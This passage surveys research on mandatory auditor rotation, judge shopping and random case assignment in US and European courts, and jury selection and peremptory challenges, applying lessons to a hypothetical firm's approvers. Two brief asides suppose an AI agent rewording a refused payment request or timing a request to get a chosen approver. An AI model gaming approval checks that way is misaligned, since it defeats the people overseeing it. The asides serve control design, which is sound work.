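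Companies that change auditors voluntarily differ from those that don't. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have something to hide. In one year, half of those 20 change auditors, perhaps because the old auditor asked awkward questions or resigned, while only four (5%) of the 80 sound companies do. Of the 14 companies with new auditors, ten (71%) have something to hide, compared with ten (12%) of the 86 that kept theirs. New auditors would appear to do far worse even if all auditors were equally good. Mandatory rotation makes the sound companies change auditors too.

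Partner changes show the same kind of selection. Gipper, Hail and Leuz's *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations* covers 3,973 changes of partner in the United States. Partners who left before their five years were up had more often led audits with restatements or inspection findings, but this was not true of those who left early for ordinary reasons such as retirement. A researcher who knew only that a partner had served briefly could easily conclude that the short service caused these problems, when the problems had caused the partner to leave early.

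A compulsory limit also affects auditors who have not yet reached it, because they know that someone else will see their work. Studies of companies that choose how long to keep their auditors can't detect this effect. Some American researchers instead studied the clients of Arthur Andersen, a large audit firm that collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Those companies had to change auditors, but they were leaving a disgraced firm in the same year that Congress rewrote the rules for everyone.

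The results look better for firm rotation in countries where it was in force. Florio reports that studies using company records from Brazil, Italy, Nigeria and Turkey found either better audits or no difference. But in Indonesia and South Korea, which both tried firm rotation and gave it up, the studies Florio cites found that audits were worse under the rule and improved after its repeal.

Only 12 of the 128 studies focused on independence. Those based on company records found that firm rotation helped. Several of these were from Spain, which had abandoned its own rotation rule in the 1990s. In experiments, firm rotation did no more than partner rotation to make auditors seem independent.

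### Italy's two limits

Italy has limited audit firms to nine years with a client since 1975. In 2006, after the collapse of the food company Parmalat and other scandals, it also began to require a new audit partner after six years. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, used data from 2006 to 2012 to separate the effects of the two rules. Changing firms always brings a new partner too, so they asked what changing the firm added beyond changing the partner.

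Horton and colleagues found no added benefit from changing firms as well as partners. Abnormal accruals and similar measures of distorted profit fell by 26% to 36% after partner changes. Share prices also followed reported profit more closely after a change of partner, and less closely after a change of firm. When the study compared only the year of a change with the year before it, the improvement in the accounts after a partner change remained, but the difference in investors' reactions disappeared. Before 2006, when Italy required only firm rotation, changing firms made little difference to the accounts.

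Horton and colleagues offer two explanations. The new firm's ignorance of the client may cancel the benefit of the new partner, in which case Italy could drop firm rotation and lose nothing. Alternatively, partner rotation may work only because another firm will arrive soon. An Italian partner who takes over in the seventh year knows that a competitor will read her files within three years, so she has a reason to correct her predecessor's mistakes. Without firm rotation, she and her colleagues could leave those mistakes uncorrected.

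Italy never had partner rotation without firm rotation, so we cannot use its data to choose between these explanations. The second fits the American evidence, where partner rotation alone seems to have achieved little, but Italy and the United States differ in many other ways.

If the first explanation is right, the firm with six approvers should replace individual approvers and keep the team. If the second is right, replacing individuals will help only if an outside team eventually takes over and reviews the old decisions.

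### The auditor's last and first years

An auditor who is about to hand over a client may work harder so her successor doesn't find her mistakes. Researchers call this the embarrassment effect, and it resembles what the loan officers in Argentina did before a handover. But the auditor also has less reason to learn anything new about a client she is about to lose.

Horton and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Cameran and others, which found that audit fees and effort in Italy rose before a compulsory change of firm. But they found no improvement in the accounts for the outgoing firm's last year, so the extra effort may have achieved little. Florio cites a study by Winn (2021) in which partners who were about to rotate moved effort away from planning and testing.

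Limiting both firms and partners can also leave one partner with little time. If an Italian firm may stay for nine years and its first partner for six, the second partner has only three years to use what she learns. Sumy National Agrarian University's *When Auditor Rotation Creates a Short Horizon*, a summary of a 2026 study by Mazza and colleagues, describes this as an unintended result of combining the rules. A firm that limits both its approvers and the team they belong to could avoid the problem by making the team's limit a multiple of the approvers' limit, such as nine years and three, so that every approver could serve a full term.

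The evidence that new auditors make more mistakes comes mostly from American studies of voluntary changes. Horton and colleagues cite findings that audit failures are more common at the start of an auditor's tenure and that audit quality is lower for the first two or three years. Troubled companies change auditors more often, so these studies probably overstate the harm of a compulsory change.

### Costs in South Korea and the United States

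South Korea required firm rotation from 2006 to 2010 and also made companies disclose their auditors' fees and hours, which few countries do. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) compared audits after a compulsory change of firm with audits by long-serving firms before 2006 and with audits after a voluntary change. Abnormal accruals did not differ significantly in either comparison. This result is less unfavorable to rotation than the Korean results that Florio cites, but it still gives no sign of a benefit.

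Companies forced to change audit firms paid higher fees than before the rule, but lower fees than other companies were paying their existing auditors at the time. Fees and hours also rose at companies that had not changed audit firms. The rule may have made all auditors more careful, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that something else raised fees across the country in those years.

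*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2020) uses PCAOB data on US audits from 2008 to 2014. On average, audits did not get worse as a partner's term went on, and there was little sign that the next partner noticed more than the previous one had. If long service were making these partners captured or careless, quality should have declined towards the end of their terms. But nobody in the sample could serve for more than five years, so the study provides little evidence about what happens after ten or 20.

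After a change of partner, auditors worked more hours and charged less, and both effects faded over the new partner's term. Audit firms also had the next partner shadow the current one before the handover. The change was more disruptive when several members of the team were new at once. Rotation may therefore seem harmless partly because audit firms spend money to limit the disruption. The contracts lawyer who approved an amendment that her predecessor had refused might have avoided the mistake by shadowing her predecessor for a month.

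Sharma, Tanyi and Litt (2017), in *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation*, found the opposite for fees, which rose after a change of partner. Reports also came out later. Both effects were larger for big clients and for audit firms outside the Big Four. The findings may conflict because the studies used different data. The PCAOB knew when partners changed, but American firms did not have to name their partners publicly until 2017, so researchers using public records had to infer the changes.

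Forecasts of the cost of firm rotation are much higher, but many come from people with an interest in the outcome. TXCPA (2024) reports that in a Government Accountability Office survey, nearly all the large audit firms that replied expected the first year's audit to cost at least 20% more. Among large audit firms and Fortune 1000 companies, 79% thought changing firms made an audit failure more likely in the early years. In South Africa, practitioners surveyed before the planned rule also expected higher costs. But according to a 2022 study that Florio cites, audit committee heads there who had already changed firms lost less knowledge than they had feared and valued the new auditors' questions more than they had expected.

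In *Competition in the Audit Market*, Gerakos and Syverson estimated the cost of mandatory rotation from companies' past choices of auditor. If a company pays more to keep its auditor than a rival would charge, the difference suggests how much it would lose if it had to switch. The published version puts the loss to American companies at about $2.7 billion with a ten-year limit and up to $5 billion with a four-year limit, compared with total audit fees of $11 billion in 2010. But the estimate also counts it as a loss when a company has to give up an auditor it may have preferred for her lack of scrutiny rather than her knowledge of its business.

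The evidence that rotation makes audits take more work is stronger than the evidence that it improves them. Researchers can count audit hours directly, and these rose in both the Korean and the American data. The effect on fees is less clear, since a new auditor may charge little to win the client. The evidence for benefits comes from indirect measures, and the results differ between countries.

Even studies that find a benefit disagree about its source. In Italy, it came from changing the partner. But Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, studied key audit matters, the topics that European auditors must identify in their reports as needing the most attention. Federsel concluded that a new firm brought a fresh look, while a new partner had a more limited influence. Both findings can be true, because examining different topics does not necessarily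 make the accounts more accurate.

### Whether rotation opened up the market

The European Union also hoped that firm rotation would help smaller audit firms compete with the Big Four. If large companies had to look for a new auditor regularly, some might choose a smaller firm. Opponents expected rotation to favor the Big Four, because they have more staff and money to spend on winning tenders.

Florio found that every study of the question was pessimistic, but they were all predictions or surveys from places where the rule did not yet apply, so until recently nobody could say who was right. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment*, presented in 2026, compared what happened after 2016 to companies subject to the EU rule and to three groups whose rules had not changed: unlisted European companies, American companies, and Italian companies, which had rotated since 1975. These comparisons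 help separate the effect of the rule from trends that affected audit firms everywhere. The fall in concentration that the EU wanted was limited or absent.

Rotation is harder because audit firms also sell tax advice and consulting, and European law forbids them to audit a company while selling it many of these services. A large company often divides this work among the Big Four, so when it has to replace its auditor, the other three may be ineligible. The data company Audit Analytics says large companies can be left with only one or two candidates. A firm with 60 eligible approvers could have the same problem with a specialised contract if most of the people who understand it had helped negotiate it.

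### Who chooses the replacement

Mandatory rotation limits how long an auditor can serve a client, but the client usually still chooses the next auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under their old three-year limit. Suppose an audit earns the auditor a profit of 100,000 euros a year. Dismissal would lose her 800,000 euros if she had eight years left, but only 100,000 if she had one. A limit therefore weakens the client's threat of dismissal as her term runs out, but a new auditor starts with a full term's profit at risk.

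In the EU, a company's audit committee must recommend at least two candidates to the board, which keeps the choice inside the company but moves it away from the managers who prepare the accounts. In Australia, a parliamentary committee recommended in 2020 that companies put their audits out to tender every ten years or explain why not. If the existing auditor won the tender, the company would retain her knowledge but would still have power over her.

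In 2017, South Africa's audit regulator announced that from 2023 a firm could audit the same company for no more than ten years. Many companies changed auditors early, but a court set the rule aside in May 2023. The early changes are weak evidence about compulsory rotation because companies that disliked the rule could wait, and the court's decision meant they never had to change.

Under a law that came into force in 2018, many South Korean companies choose their own auditor for six years, and the financial regulator then names one for the next three. During those three years the auditor has little reason to please the client, which didn't hire her and can't dismiss her. But the company could still offer her future business, and she has to learn its affairs knowing she will probably leave soon.

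This rule could help show whether who chooses the auditor matters more than how long the auditor serves. Researchers would need to compare the regulator's auditors with new auditors chosen by similar companies. The regulator's auditor is usually new too, so a simple comparison of the six years with the three would not separate the effect of being new from the effect of being chosen by the regulator. Korea's regulator had already imposed auditors on some companies before this law. Horton and colleagues list a 2004 study of those cases, but only as one of a handful of papers on compulsory changes, and those papers' results conflict.

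The pollution audits in Gujarat are the best evidence that it matters who chooses the auditor, although the researchers changed the auditors' pay and checked their work at the same time. A firm could test the effect of that choice alone on its own approvers. The departments that submit requests would pick the new approver from the pool for half of the vacancies, selected by lot, and somebody with no stake in the requests would pick for the other half. Both groups of approvers would be equally new and serve equally long, so if those picked by the departments let through more planted bad requests, the firm would know that the difference came from who picked them.

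## Court data on random case assignment and judge shopping

Companies usually choose their own auditors, but courts try to stop the parties to a lawsuit from choosing their judge. Most American courts do this by assigning cases at random. Judge shopping means filing or refiling a case to get a preferred judge.

### A lottery with one ticket

Federal lawsuits in the United States begin in one of 94 district courts. Ganglmair, Helmers and Love explain in *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (2024) that each court decides how to divide cases among its judges, and that nearly all use some kind of random draw. But many districts have several divisions, and the draw usually covers only the judges of the division where the plaintiff filed. A plaintiff who wants a particular judge has a one in eight chance of getting him in a division with eight judges, and is certain to get him in a division where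 he is the only judge.

Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became the only district judge in Waco, Texas, in September 2018. In the year before he arrived, Waco received about three patent suits a quarter. Over the next three years, the Western District of Texas, which includes Waco, received about 140 a quarter, and almost all of them went to Albright. By 2021, Waco had 25% of all US patent suits. A company with a place of business anywhere in the district, which also includes the technology hub of Austin, could be sued in Waco, even if it had no link to the town itself.

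Albright gave interviews and speeches to attract patent owners, and he scheduled trials about 18 months ahead. The US patent office can review and cancel a patent, but this also takes about 18 months, and the office has often refused to start a review if a trial would finish first. An early trial date could therefore protect a weak patent. Ganglmair and colleagues don't suggest that anyone bribed Albright.

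In July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered a random draw among 12 judges for new patent suits filed in Waco. Albright's share of suits unrelated to earlier ones fell from 100% to 11%. Ganglmair and colleagues compared the district with other district courts in the same months and estimate that the order cut filings by 54 a month, from an average of 76. Owners of valuable but weak patents were especially likely to stop filing. Because the draw assigned cases at random, the researchers could also compare Albright's cases with those of other judges. His cases had earlier trial dates, and defendants in them were less likely to argue that the patent covered something unpatentable.

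The estimated 71% drop probably overstates the decline in suits. After the order, the court still sent a new suit to the judge who already had one from the same plaintiff about the same patent. Ganglmair and colleagues excluded these related suits from the months after the order, but apparently not from the months before it. Bloomberg Law's *The West Texas Exodus in Patent Law Didn’t Materialize* reports a drop of only 22%, from 82 suits a month in the first half of 2022 to 64 a month from August to December. Two of the three researchers who made the 71% estimate also received funding from a trade association for technology companies, which are often sued over patents.

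Judge Albright kept much of Waco's patent work after random assignment began because related suits still went to him. An even split among the 12 judges would have given him about 8% of the cases, but Goodwin's *The Impact of New Patent Litigation Assignments* (2023) found that he received nearly 50% in the first seven months. He still had 48% in the second quarter of 2024, according to RPX's *Judge Albright Still Sees Most of Waco’s Patent Cases*. But his total fell from more than 700 new patent suits in 2022 to 124 in 2024, according to Curriden's *Judge Gilstrap Again the King of Patent Litigation* (2025).

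Ganglmair and colleagues, whose data end in October 2023, saw no clear sign that the missing suits had moved to other courts. In 2025, however, the neighbouring Eastern District of Texas received 1,245 patent suits, nearly double its 2023 total, while the Western District received 531. One Eastern District judge, Rodney Gilstrap, handled 19% of all new US patent litigation that year, according to RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Was Still on Top in 2025* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) links this to the order in Waco. The order ended one judge's dominance of patent suits, but plaintiffs could still find another judge they liked. Some of that preference may be harmless, since plaintiffs value the Eastern District judges' long experience of patent trials, according to The Global Legal Post's *US district court patent filings hit 10-year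 high in 2025*.

In April 2026 Albright announced he would leave the bench at the end of August. He had 446 undecided motions in September 2025, nearly twice as many as any other district judge in the three states of his region, according to Bloomberg Law's *Albright Leaves Hundreds of Cases for Busy Colleagues to Finish* (2026). When one person handles most of the work, colleagues have to take over a lot of it after he leaves.

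### Suits against government policies

In 2019 Matthew Kacsmaryk became the only federal district judge in the Amarillo division of the Northern District of Texas. Activist lawyers began filing cases there, and he issued nationwide orders on immigration policy, protections for transgender workers and the abortion drug mifepristone. Where lawyers filed a case could therefore affect, at least for a time, which policies applied to the whole country.

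The Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, responded in March 2024. Under its policy, a district should draw from all its judges when a suit seeks to block or require a state or federal policy statewide or nationwide. Its *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* also suggests that a judge who sits alone in a division could share cases with judges elsewhere. The policy doesn't cover criminal or bankruptcy cases, and critics complained that it seemed to leave out patent cases too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Issues Guidance to Courts on New Judge Shopping Policy* (2024).

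The Conference could not make the courts comply, because federal law leaves case assignment to each district. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Judicial Conference issues policy regarding random assignment of judges* (2024) reports that three Republican senators urged chief judges to ignore the policy. One of them, Thom Tillis, had asked the Conference in 2021 to study the problem in patent cases. Later in March 2024, the chief judge of the Northern District of Texas wrote to Senator Chuck Schumer that its judges had decided not to change their system. Plaintiffs could therefore still choose to file in Amarillo.

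### Ways round the lottery

Each of the common ways round a lottery has a rule that answers it, though none of the rules is complete.

| What the plaintiff does | Rule that answers it | What the plaintiff can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the suit after an unwelcome draw and files it again | The new suit goes back to the first judge | Find somebody else to bring a similar suit |
| Claims that the suit is related to one a preferred judge already has | The court decides what is related and defines it narrowly | Keep a preferred judge for suits that really are related |
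| Files in a division with one judge | The court draws from the whole district | Choose another district |
| Files in a district with favourable judges | The law requires a link between the defendant and the district | Sue large companies, which have links to many districts |

Federal rules also discourage repeated refiling. A plaintiff can usually withdraw a suit once at an early stage and sue again, but withdrawing the same claim a second time normally counts as losing it.

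Limiting plaintiffs' choice of district can have large effects, though the effects may not last. In 2017 the Supreme Court made it harder to sue companies for patent infringement outside their home districts. According to Finnegan, a law firm, the Eastern District of Texas's share of patent suits then fell from more than 40% to 10% within a few years, before plaintiffs returned.

Sending a case back to its earlier judge stops a plaintiff who dislikes that judge from trying to get another, but it also lets a plaintiff who likes the judge keep her. The firm with six approvers could avoid this second effect by sending back only the requests that the earlier approver had refused and randomly choosing an approver for all others. It would have to recognise a refused request that an AI agent had reworded, for example by comparing the supplier, amount and bank account.

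### Testing whether a draw was random

Federal appeals courts hear cases in panels of three judges, and scholars long assumed that the courts formed these panels at random. Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, tested this with five years of calendars from all 12 regional appeals courts, covering 10,364 panels. Any single panel could have come from a fair draw, so they compared the overall mix with what chance would produce:

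1. For each court and year, they listed the judges and the share of panels on which each one sat.
2. A computer drew the same number of panels at random, giving each judge the same share on average.
3. It counted the panels with zero, one, two and three judges appointed by Republican presidents.
4. It repeated this 100,000 times. The averages gave the expected number of panels of each kind.
5. For each kind, Chilton and Levy subtracted the expected number from the actual number, squared the difference and divided it by the expected number. The sum of the four results is the chi-squared statistic, which grows as the actual panels depart from the expected mix.

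The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, had 505 panels with no Republican appointee, compared with an expected 442. This adds 63²/442, or 9.0, to the statistic. It had 900 panels with one Republican appointee, compared with an expected 999, which adds another 9.8. The full statistic was 21.8, and a fair draw would produce one that large less than 1% of the time.

Chilton and Levy treated a court's result as evidence of a non-random process if a fair draw would produce it less than 10% of the time. Four of the 12 courts met this standard. If all the draws had been fair, one or two courts would probably have met it by luck, and the chance of four or more would have been below 3%.

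This conclusion depends on how one counts panels. If a court draws three judges and they sit together for three days, the main analysis counts three panels. Tripling all the counts triples the statistic, so a value of 3.6, which fair draws exceed about 30% of the time, would become 10.8, which they exceed only about 1% of the time.

In *Some of the math in the November 8, 2014 draft*, Corrigan-Gibbs and Winstein (2014) raised this problem with an earlier version of the study. They also objected that the draft ran 12 tests on each court and counted a court as failing if any one test was positive. With fair draws and independent tests, more than eight of the 12 courts would fail on average, and the draft had found only seven. The published version uses one test per court. It also adds an analysis that leaves out a panel if the same three judges had sat together in the previous seven days. Only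 two courts failed in that analysis, and chance would produce two or more failures about a third of the time. Chilton and Levy still consider their evidence strong, partly because keeping some panels together for longer than others can itself make the process less random.

Even a clear departure from randomness doesn't prove manipulation, because courts arrange panels around holidays, illness, conflicts of interest and the preferences of semi-retired judges. SoCal Appellate's *Are panels really random?* (2017) reports that Levy interviewed 35 judges and senior administrators at five appeals courts and concluded that strictly random selection is "a myth". But Wiggin and Dana's *How Fair Are Appellate Panel Selections* describes a case of deliberate manipulation, in which Elbert Tuttle, a chief judge in the 1960s, put at least two liberal judges on each panel to make sure that his court enforced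 desegregation. If the firm tests its own draws, it should simulate them using only the approvers who were on duty, or ordinary holidays could look like tampering.

### Tampering and secrecy in court software

As in Madagascar's customs service, the people who run the software may be able to steer the draw. BTA's *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System* reports that Bulgaria's Supreme Judicial Council found failures in the case assignment system in November 2014, after investigating how the Sofia City Court chose a judge for the insolvency of Corporate Commercial Bank. The court said internet problems had kept it from sending the record of the first draw, but the council found no evidence of this. Bivol, an investigative news site, reported that one juror at the same court had been on 24 of a senior judge's 27 cases, far too many to be chance.

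Bulgaria's later, centralised system also had weaknesses. In April 2020 the Prosecutor's Office of Bulgaria announced an investigation after an audit found that a user with access to one court could assign cases in another. The logs also showed suspicious activity that looked like attempts at manipulation, but this doesn't prove that anyone succeeded. The company that develops Bulgaria's current court system says it has since made the draw more transparent.

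In Poland, the dispute has been more about secrecy and control than about proven tampering. The Ministry of Justice's SLPS software began randomly assigning judges to cases under a 2017 law. Poland's Supreme Administrative Court ruled in 2021 that the algorithm could be public information, but Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm* reports that a Warsaw court did not extend this ruling to the source code. The Warsaw court thought that professional bodies, not the public, should oversee such tools.

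The ministry published a 46-page description of the algorithm. An engineer at Moje Państwo, a Polish transparency foundation, objected that people could not fully trust the draw even with the source code, because they would also need the list of judges, each judge's share of cases and a public source of randomness, such as lottery results or share prices. The firm could meet this standard by numbering its requests and publishing the list of approvers each afternoon, then using that evening's national lottery numbers in a published formula so that anyone could repeat the calculation. The firm would have to close the list of requests before the lottery draw, or an agent could wait for the numbers and time its request to get a particular approver.

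In October 2025 the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, announced that Poland would randomly select only the rapporteur on each three-judge panel. The head of the court department would choose the other two judges under a set procedure. According to 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025), he justified the change by saying that one person in the ministry had been able to determine who got which case. But two judges can outvote the third, so the department head would choose each panel's majority. An opinion article in Brussels Signal, which is critical of the government, warns that court presidents could use this to pick panels for political cases. If Żurek was right about the old system, the change moves the power to steer cases from the ministry to the courts.

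### Germany's fixed plan

German courts assign cases by a written plan instead of a lottery. Under the constitution, nobody may be removed from the jurisdiction of their lawful judge. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 16 January 2017* explains that general rules must therefore determine in advance, as clearly as possible, which court, panel and judge will decide each case. At the regional court in Bonn, for example, a committee adopts the plan at the start of each year. *German Judicial Self-Government* reports that courts often divide cases by a party's name.

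| | Lottery | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Nobody knows the judge until the draw | Anyone who knows the plan can often work out the judge before filing |
| Auditability | Checking one case requires a full record of the draw | Anyone can compare one case with the plan |
| Specialisation | Possible if the court draws only from specialists | Possible if the plan gives a subject to specialists |

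A fixed plan mainly stops people inside the court from choosing a judge for a case they already know about, and gives less protection against the parties. Suppose the firm sends all requests from suppliers whose names begin with A to J to the same approver for a year. A manager can't quietly move a contract to a more lenient colleague, but each supplier knows whom to win over and will deal with her repeatedly, which makes bribery easier in the formal models. A corporate group could also choose which of its subsidiaries signs the contract. An honest lottery makes all of this harder.

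A plan can also be inflexible. *Lawful Judge and Efficiency in Case Assignment* notes that the strict German interpretation hindered some proposals to make courts more efficient. A firm with such a plan couldn't send an urgent payment to whichever approver was free unless the plan already allowed it.

The firm could combine the two methods. A written plan would preserve expertise by sending each kind of request to a group of qualified approvers, and a lottery within each group would make the approver hard to predict. But if only one approver can read an indemnity clause, every supplier will know who decides its contracts, just as patent owners knew who would hear their cases in Waco. The firm would have to train at least one more approver before a lottery could help.

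## Jury draws, peremptory challenges and grand juries

American courts choose jurors by lot, but the draw only partly determines who serves. Many people never answer the summons, judges excuse others, and in every state except Arizona the lawyers can remove some of those who are left.

### From the source list to the jury box

A court draws names at random from a source list, usually of voters or licensed drivers. It writes to the people drawn, drops those who don't qualify and excuses some for hardship. The table shows what happened to the 24,000 people Boone County sent a questionnaire to in 2023, according to Missouri Courts.

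| What happened | People | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The letter came back | 4,197 | Presumably an out-of-date address |
| No response | 4,237 | The person's own choice |
| Disqualified | 1,552 | Legal requirements |
| Excused | 1,668 | Personal circumstances |
| Not assigned a week of service | 2,421 | Probably chance |
| Assigned a week but not called in | 6,828 | Probably chance and the number of trials |
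| Excused before trial, or failed to report | 343 | Personal circumstances or choice |
| Reported but did not serve | 2,244 | Questioning, challenges and chance |
| Served on a jury | 510 | |

Almost half of the 24,000 dropped out in the first four rows, for reasons that had little to do with chance. People who move often are probably harder to reach, and hourly workers lose more pay by serving. Arizona, for example, pays jurors a basic $12 a day.

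Jury service is compulsory, but courts seldom punish people who ignore a summons. The share of people summoned who don't respond or don't turn up rose from 9% in 2007 to 16% in 2022, according to NCSC, a research centre for state courts. Oregon Courts reports that 29% of the people summoned there in 2025 did not respond. Non-response is a bigger problem for citizens' assemblies, which people are free to decline.

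Those who do report go to a courtroom in a group called the jury pool, where the judge and lawyers question them. The judge can remove any number of people for cause, meaning for a stated reason such as bias or hardship. Each side can also use a few peremptory challenges to remove prospective jurors without giving a reason. In Florida each side gets three to ten, depending on the seriousness of the charge.

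*Down to the Last Strike* (Kostyshak and Sukhatme, 2025) tracked jury pools in a large Florida county. Out of every 100 people, judges removed 36 for cause, lawyers removed 21 by peremptory challenge, 23 came too late in the random order to be needed, and 20 sat on the jury. In federal courts, an average of 54 people came to the courtroom for each jury in the year to September 2025, and judges and lawyers removed 38% of them, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts—National Petit Juror Service*. Athens had no stage for removing jurors and seated those its lottery had chosen.

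### Removing the jurors each side fears most

Suppose a court needs three jurors and draws five people. Each has a score from 0 to 100 for how readily they would convict: 10, 35, 55, 70 and 95. The prosecutor removes the person with the lowest score and the defence removes the person with the highest. The remaining jurors have scores of 35, 55 and 70, which looks like a fair compromise.

But challenges can also make a jury more one-sided. Suppose half the population leans towards conviction and half towards acquittal. Three people drawn at random will all lean the same way 25% of the time. If the court draws five and each side removes one, this rises to 37.5%, because when four of the five lean the same way, the side they favour removes the fifth. Flanagan (2015), in *Peremptory Challenges and Jury Selection*, proves more generally that under the two most common American procedures, peremptory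 challenges make it more likely that everyone on the jury comes from the same end of the spectrum of opinion. He also shows that no procedure for peremptory challenges unambiguously makes such juries less likely.

Challenges are more effective at excluding a small group. A random jury of three has a 27% chance of including at least one of the 10% of people most reluctant to convict, but this falls to 8% after one challenge per side. Excluding these people makes the trial fairer if they would acquit anyone whatever the evidence. But if they belong to an ethnic minority and have learned from experience to doubt the police, excluding them removes a point of view the jury needed.

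Moro and Van der Linden (2021), in *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation*, compare two jury selection procedures used in practice. Under the Struck procedure, lawyers see everyone in the pool before they challenge anyone. Under Strike and Replace, they see people one at a time and must decide without knowing who would come next. In the paper's model, Struck excludes extreme jurors more effectively, because lawyers who can see the whole pool can save their challenges for the jurors least favourable to their side, but it leaves minorities less well represented.

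Letting people veto their approvers would also give the requester a one-sided advantage, because both sides in a trial have challenges but usually only the requester takes part in a request for sign-off. If 12 of the firm's 60 employees are compromised, a random panel of three has a compromised majority 9.9% of the time. If the firm instead draws five people and the requesting department knows who is honest and can remove two, the chance rises to 25.9%. The firm could still remove approvers for cause, for example if they would benefit from the contract.

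### How the jury pool affects verdicts

Comparing the verdicts of different juries can mislead, because lawyers choose jurors with the case in mind. For example, a prosecutor with weak evidence may try harder to remove Black jurors. If her cases then end in acquittal, the weak evidence may explain it more than the makeup of the jury.

Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, avoided this by studying the jury pool before the lawyers had removed anyone. They used more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010, with about 27 people in a typical pool and six on the jury. Who turns up for jury service varies from day to day, so one Black defendant may face an all-white pool while another with a similar case faces a pool with two Black members. Neither the evidence nor the lawyers influence the pool's makeup, so if conviction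 rates differ systematically between such pools, the pool is the likely cause.

Juries drawn from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants, but the gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black person.

The gap disappeared even if that person did not sit on the jury. One explanation is that a prosecutor who uses a challenge to remove a Black juror can't use it on somebody else, so the remaining white jurors may be more favourable to the defendant. The result therefore measures the effect of the pool, and we can't use it to estimate how much difference one seated Black juror makes.

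This reasoning holds only if jury pools are random. Kostyshak and Sukhatme checked this by comparing characteristics of the pools in the county they studied with those of the defendants, lawyers and cases. Nine of the 96 comparisons were statistically significant, compared with about five expected by chance, but the differences were very small.

Kostyshak and Sukhatme then looked for differences between jurors that race, age and sex don't capture. They compared defendants whose lawyers had used every peremptory challenge with those whose lawyers had one left. A lawyer who has run out may still face a juror she wanted to remove, while a lawyer with a challenge left probably doesn't. Black defendants whose lawyers had run out were about 19 percentage points more likely to be convicted. This comparison is weaker evidence than one based on the jury pool alone, because lawyers decide how many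 challenges to use. But the result hardly changed when they controlled for the type of evidence, the charges and the lawyers' experience.

### Whether to keep peremptory challenges

Defenders of peremptory challenges argue that some biased people will assure a judge that they can be fair, so a challenge for cause won't remove them. They also think the lawyers know better than the judge which biases matter in a case. Schwartz and Schwartz (1996), in *The Challenge of Peremptory Challenges*, add that removing people with extreme views makes agreement easier. Almost all American criminal juries must be unanimous, so one such person can prevent a verdict.

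The main objection is that lawyers use challenges to remove people because of their race. In a study of death penalty trials in North Carolina, prosecutors removed 52.6% of eligible Black jurors and 25.7% of the others. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the US Supreme Court banned deliberate racial challenges and set out a test with three steps:

1. The party who objects must give evidence that suggests discrimination.
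2. The lawyer who made the challenge must offer a reason unrelated to race.
3. The judge decides whether the challenge was deliberate discrimination.

A lawyer can easily pass the second step by saying, for example, that a juror avoided eye contact. The judge must then guess at a motive that the lawyer may not fully understand herself. *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* (McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arizona's appeal courts found a violation in only 4.4% of the cases where they ruled on a *Batson* claim. In Tennessee, more than 100 defendants made such claims over almost 25 years, and none got a conviction reversed.

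In 2018 Washington State dropped the need to prove intentional discrimination when objecting to a peremptory challenge. Its judges must now refuse a challenge if an objective observer could view race as a factor. Appeal courts there reversed only one peremptory challenge between 1995 and 2017, but have reversed at least eight since the change.

*Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009) examined 277 civil trials and found that race influenced both sides' peremptory challenges, but that the effects cancelled out in the jury's final racial makeup. Larger juries did much more for diversity. Challenges that cancel out could still do harm, because each side may have removed the jurors most likely to disagree with it.

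England and Wales abolished peremptory challenges in 1988 and Canada did so in 2019, partly because of concern about discrimination. Arizona became the first US state to abolish them in January 2022. McMurdie and colleagues compared trials in Maricopa County, where most Arizonans live, before and after the change:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal juries that could not agree | 27 of 409 (6.6%) | 13 of 195 (6.7%) |
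| Charges on which the jury convicted | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| Average time to choose a jury | 0.72 days | 0.78 days |
| Average number of prospective jurors per seated juror | 4.3 | 3.1 |

Schwartz and Schwartz's argument implies that hung juries would become more common, but their rate barely changed. The loss of non-white jurors between the pool and the final jury fell by about a third in criminal cases and a sixth in civil cases. The loss of Hispanic jurors fell in criminal cases but rose in civil ones. McMurdie, a judge who had petitioned for the reform, and his colleagues acknowledge that other things changed too. Courts began to use more questionnaires, the state raised jurors' pay late in 2022, and the pandemic may have affected who came to court.

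Halper and Kashner (2024), in *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race*, found that the gap in conviction rates between Hispanic and other defendants in Maricopa County, Arizona, fell by about 13 percentage points relative to New Mexico, which kept peremptory challenges. The gap did not change in trials without a jury, which suggests that the cause involved juries. But Halper and Kashner had no data on the jurors and inferred defendants' ethnicity from their surnames. The comparison with New Mexico also can't rule out an effect of Arizona's new questionnaires and longer questioning.

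This seems to conflict with Kostyshak and Sukhatme, who suggest that giving both sides more challenges could help Black defendants by making juries less variable. Both could be right, since one more challenge may help a defendant whose lawyer has run out, while abolition also takes away the prosecutor's challenges. The studies also concern different groups in different states. In *Justice System Actors' Perceptions of the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges in Arizona*, Fradella, Spohn and colleagues surveyed 195 people in the justice system and found that judges and lawyers differed significantly in how much they supported abolition.

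### Grand juries and the power to refuse

Before a trial jury decides whether someone is guilty, a grand jury decides whether prosecutors may bring the charge. Federal prosecutors normally need this approval, called an indictment, for serious crimes. This makes the federal grand jury the closest precedent for giving sign-off authority to people chosen by lot.

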